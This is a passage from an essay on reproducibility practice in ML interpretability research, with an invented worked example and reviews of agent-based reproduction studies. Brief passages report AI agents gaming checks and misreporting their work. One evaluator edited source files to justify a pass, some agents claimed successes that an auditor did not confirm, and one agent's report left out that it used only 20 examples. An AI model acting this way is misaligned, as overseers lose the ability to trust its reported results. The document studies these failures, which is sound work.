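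ReScience C used to publish challenge reports, such as the one on StylEx, that open with a reproducibility summary under fixed headings: scope, methodology, results, what was easy, what was difficult, and communication with the original authors. Missing artifacts usually appear under "what was difficult", but authors don't have to say which claim each difficulty affects.

The NeurIPS paper checklist is for researchers reporting original work. They answer each question with yes, no or n/a, point to the relevant section of their paper, and may justify the answer in a sentence or two. One question is whether they disclose what others need to reproduce their main experimental results.

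None of these four venues requires replicators to justify a substitute, but the organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge did. According to Hugging Face (2026), which ran the event with the research site alphaXiv, participants could replace a proprietary model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, provided the model was not the paper's research contribution. They had to document which model replaced which, why the two were comparable, and what effect they expected the change to have. In interpretability the model is often the object of study, so the exemption would rarely apply, but replicators should still document all three points.

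The challenge's scoring was less helpful. Each claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a test at toy scale, and none for anything else. A careful but inconclusive result therefore earned nothing, which gave participants a reason to present weak failures to reproduce a claim as falsifications. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers.

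### Nine practices

Replicators should split the original paper into separate claims and state the scope of each. A single verdict on a whole paper hides which parts the replicators tested. The two student teams that reproduced *Label-Free Explainability* reached opposite verdicts partly because only one of them divided a claim into four. FORRT's *Execution of Reproductions*, part of a handbook from a network for open research training, also recommends explaining why the chosen claims matter.

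Next comes a table of every difference in protocol, like the one in Jacopin's paper, that marks those that could change a verdict. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a good format for gaps in the original description. For each gap, they record where it occurs, what is missing, what they chose and why, how sensitive the result is to that choice, and which results it affects. The sensitivity entry lets readers tell a harmless change of software version from a change that could hide the effect.

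When a setting is missing, the original authors may still know it. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 63.5% overall, and with 85% when the authors helped. Authors who answer may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole difference. The report should include the authors' reply or state that none came, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the setting has been forgotten or nobody asked about it.

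If the setting remains unknown, replicators should test a range of values. If they test only one, a failure could mean that the claim is false or that they guessed the wrong value. However, testing many values can produce false positives. Testing 8 steering strengths at 10 positions makes 80 tests, and about four will pass a 5% threshold even if there is no effect. Replicators should therefore report the whole grid, choose the best setting on one set of prompts, and measure the effect on another. Seeds and the number of repeats, however, have no correct value to search for. Wang and colleagues had their human reproducers fix both before seeing any scores, and did not let them keep repeating valid runs to get closer to the published result.

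The report should give training length in tokens or steps, because the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. The LICO replicators, for example, matched the published number of epochs on ImageNet but not the number of updates. Even matching the number of steps doesn't guarantee that a mechanism has formed, as the experiments on grokking showed. The report should therefore also include a measure of convergence, ideally one that tracks the mechanism itself, such as the effect of removing an attention head at each of the last few checkpoints.

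Effects need absolute values and baselines, because ratios alone can mislead, as in the rhyme experiments. A null result also needs a minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest effect that the design could have told apart from none. For two success rates near *p*, each measured on *n* independent trials, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

MDE ≈ 2.8 √(2p(1 − p)/n)

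With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, this is 20 percentage points. Similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. If they come in groups of *m* whose results have a correlation of ρ, *n* should be replaced by

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Replicators should register their criteria for success before running the experiment, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why a near miss counts. The criteria should include how close a number has to be. Wang and colleagues had five people run each experiment separately, then took the mean x̄ and standard deviation *s* of their results. They counted another result as compatible if it lay within *r* of the mean, where

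r = the larger of 2.78 s √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of |x̄|

This tolerance adjusts to how much the experiment's results vary, whereas a fixed limit such as 5% may be too strict for one experiment and too loose for another.

A failed replication should be reported as "not recovered" unless the test could have refuted the claim. Refuting a claim about one model requires that model's weights and a positive control. Refuting a general claim requires a substitute model that should have the mechanism if the claim is true. In the probability model, this means that both *t* and *d* are high. Jacopin adopted the "not recovered" wording after review.

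Replicators can also release their own artifacts in tiers, so that a restriction on one doesn't prevent the release of the others. Raw outputs, logs and scoring code let readers recheck the numbers. The full code, prompts, settings and software environment let them rerun the study. Weights, checkpoints and trained dictionaries let them examine the same network.

Wang and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers, starting either from the authors' code or from a package with repaired code, a working environment, launch scripts and a guide. The agents succeeded 76.4% of the time with the authors' code and 92.6% of the time with the package. These rates would be lower for papers in general, because the test included only results that people had already reproduced.

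### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the original paper. A company trains a six-layer language model with 48 attention heads on program code. After code such as "print(items[0", the model has to close the square bracket before the round one. The paper makes four claims:

- **A.** In this model, switching off head 3 in layer 4 lowers the accuracy of choosing the right closing bracket from 92% to 41%.
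- **B.** Small language models trained on code generally rely on one such head.
- **C.** The head forms in the first tenth of training.
- **D.** A new scoring method finds the head without switching off every head in turn.

The company released the training text, prompts and analysis code, but no weights. The replicators emailed the authors, who replied that they had used in-house attention code they couldn't share and had trained "until the loss levelled off" without recording the number of tokens.

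| | Original | Replication | Could it change a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Not released | Three new models with different seeds | Yes, it rules out a test of A |
| Attention | Previous 256 tokens only | All previous tokens | Yes, for B, C and D |
| Training length | Unknown | 20 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 250 million | Yes, for B and C |
| Convergence | Not reported | Over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell by 0.4% and the effect of removing the head changed by less than 2 points | Yes, for B |
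| Replacement for a removed head's output | Not stated | Zero and the average output, with results within 3 points of each other | No |
| Training text and prompts | Public | The same | No |

The replicators registered their criteria before training. They planned to find the most damaging head on 200 prompts and measure its effect on another 200. Because the prompts came in groups of ten with an assumed correlation of 0.1, the second set had an effective sample size of only about 105. At an accuracy of 90%, this gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 12 points. They would count B as recovered if the drop reached 12 points in all three models, and as partly recovered if it did in one or two. They would count D as recovered if the method ranked the most damaging head first in every model with a detectable drop.

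As a positive control, they ran the same code on a small public model with a known bracket head and found it.

| Model | Accuracy, all heads on | Most damaging head off | Random head off, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 90% | 58% | 89% |
| Seed 2 | 91% | 62% | 90% |
| Seed 3 | 89% | 84% | 88% |

The drop first reached 12 points after 2.25 billion tokens for seed 1 and 3 billion for seed 2.

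| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not tested | This needs the original weights |
| B | Partly recovered | Two of three models rely heavily on one head; the 5-point drop in the third is too small for this design to distinguish from none |
| C | Undetermined | The heads formed 11% and 15% of the way through these runs, but the length of the original run is unknown |
| D | Recovered in two models | The method ranked the right head first of 48 in both; the third had no clear head to find |

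The verdict on C shows why the missing training length matters. If the replicators had trained for 40 billion tokens, the same heads would have formed 6% and 8% of the way through, and the claim would have seemed confirmed. The authors could have avoided this by stating how many tokens into training their head appeared.

For seed 3, the replicators also tried switching off two heads at once, which lowered accuracy to 55%. This suggests that the two heads can compensate for each other, but the replicators had not registered the test, so they report this explanation as a hypothesis. They also can't tell whether the wider attention affected the result. Training the same three seeds with attention limited to 256 tokens would be the most useful next experiment.

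### Do checks catch the problems?

*The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by reading the report and rerunning the code. The researchers tested it on 30 projects. Ten were replications of established results by AI agents, ten were AI agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories written by people. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. The standard was strict, since a project passed a check only if it did so in all three runs of the evaluator.

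In one project, an AI agent replicated a circuit that predicts acronyms and reported a logit correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The first agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention. Because the rerun scored higher, a reader who checked only whether the circuit performed at least as well as claimed would have missed the problem, as the human expert who checked the project did. Listing the number of examples in a protocol table would have exposed it.

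Human experts found 87 failures across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. *The Story is Not the Science* treats the additional 51 as real problems, and the experts rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5. However, all three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one examined each project. When MechEvalAgent could not run code, its average agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, which suggests that only reading a report is a poor way to check it.

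The system is less reliable at testing whether a finding carries over to another model, which is the question that matters most for substitutes. It sometimes checked only for a broad similarity, such as whether the early layers had a similar function, which the experts considered insufficient. In early runs, it also occasionally edited the source files to justify a pass.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers in general. It used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, each with one fixed target result, a tolerance and a computing budget. Each of four agents attempted every paper once.

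| What the original authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% (14 of 34 papers) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code | 15% (5 of 33) |

The rows cover different papers, so missing artifacts may not explain the whole decline. The study also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents might do better.

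The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed success in 128 runs, but a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10. Another underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, random variation or the original paper was at fault, because nobody reproduced these results by hand. "Not recovered" would be the right verdict for those runs too.

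The most common process failure, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually compared a component with a published value before using much compute. Such a check would also help human replicators, and would have caught Jacopin's wrong CLT input earlier.

Checklists take much less effort than reruns, but authors can fill them in carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Authors have to explain each "no", but about 45% of the 2,074 explanations in the main track were blank or at most ten words long. In 15.5% of the main-track checklists, authors answered no to a general question, such as whether they had used any artifacts,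 and then yes to a follow-up that made sense only after a yes. The abstract gives 6% for such contradictions without explaining the difference.

Length is a crude measure of quality, since a short answer like "We trained no models" can be complete. The study also didn't check whether the "yes" answers were true. Still, authors answered questions about experiments and artifacts better than those about ethics and risks, perhaps because their papers already contained the details. Venues would probably learn more about substitutes from a required protocol table than from another yes-or-no question.

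### If reproducibility can't be enforced

Hicsonmez and colleagues think conferences won't require code any time soon. At the five major conferences they studied, only 40–50% of papers come with code, depending on the venue, and the share fell at all five in 2025. They propose that conferences at least make results verifiable. Authors would submit training and evaluation logs, the model's outputs, and the code that scores those outputs. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and rerun the scoring, and the conference would publish a status for each paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "unavailable".

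Critics could object that reviewers already have too much to do. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, a short scoring script took about 5 minutes to check and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Others want conferences to go further and require the full code, as the database conference VLDB does. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that privacy, licences, security and commercial interests sometimes prevent this. Drummond objects that reproducibility isn't essential to science, and that compulsory code would make acceptance depend only on narrow technical criteria. This objection is weaker against the milder proposal, which adds checks of the logs and the scoring without requiring the full code.

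More seriously, as Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge, authors could forge the outputs, and logs don't reveal every leak of test data into training. Rerunning the scoring shows that the reported score follows from the submitted outputs, but not that the described experiment produced those outputs. For a claim about a model's internals, the rerun could confirm how often steering changed a word, but not whether the researchers steered the right feature.

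The proposal would still be an improvement for closed models, because a company can release outputs without releasing weights. Conference rules don't apply to papers that companies publish themselves, so Anthropic would have to do this voluntarily. For the rhyme experiment, it could publish the completions of all 25 poems with the scoring code. Readers could then see how many of the completions in the reported 70% ended in exactly the injected word, and how many counted for some other reason, like the line ending in "hare".
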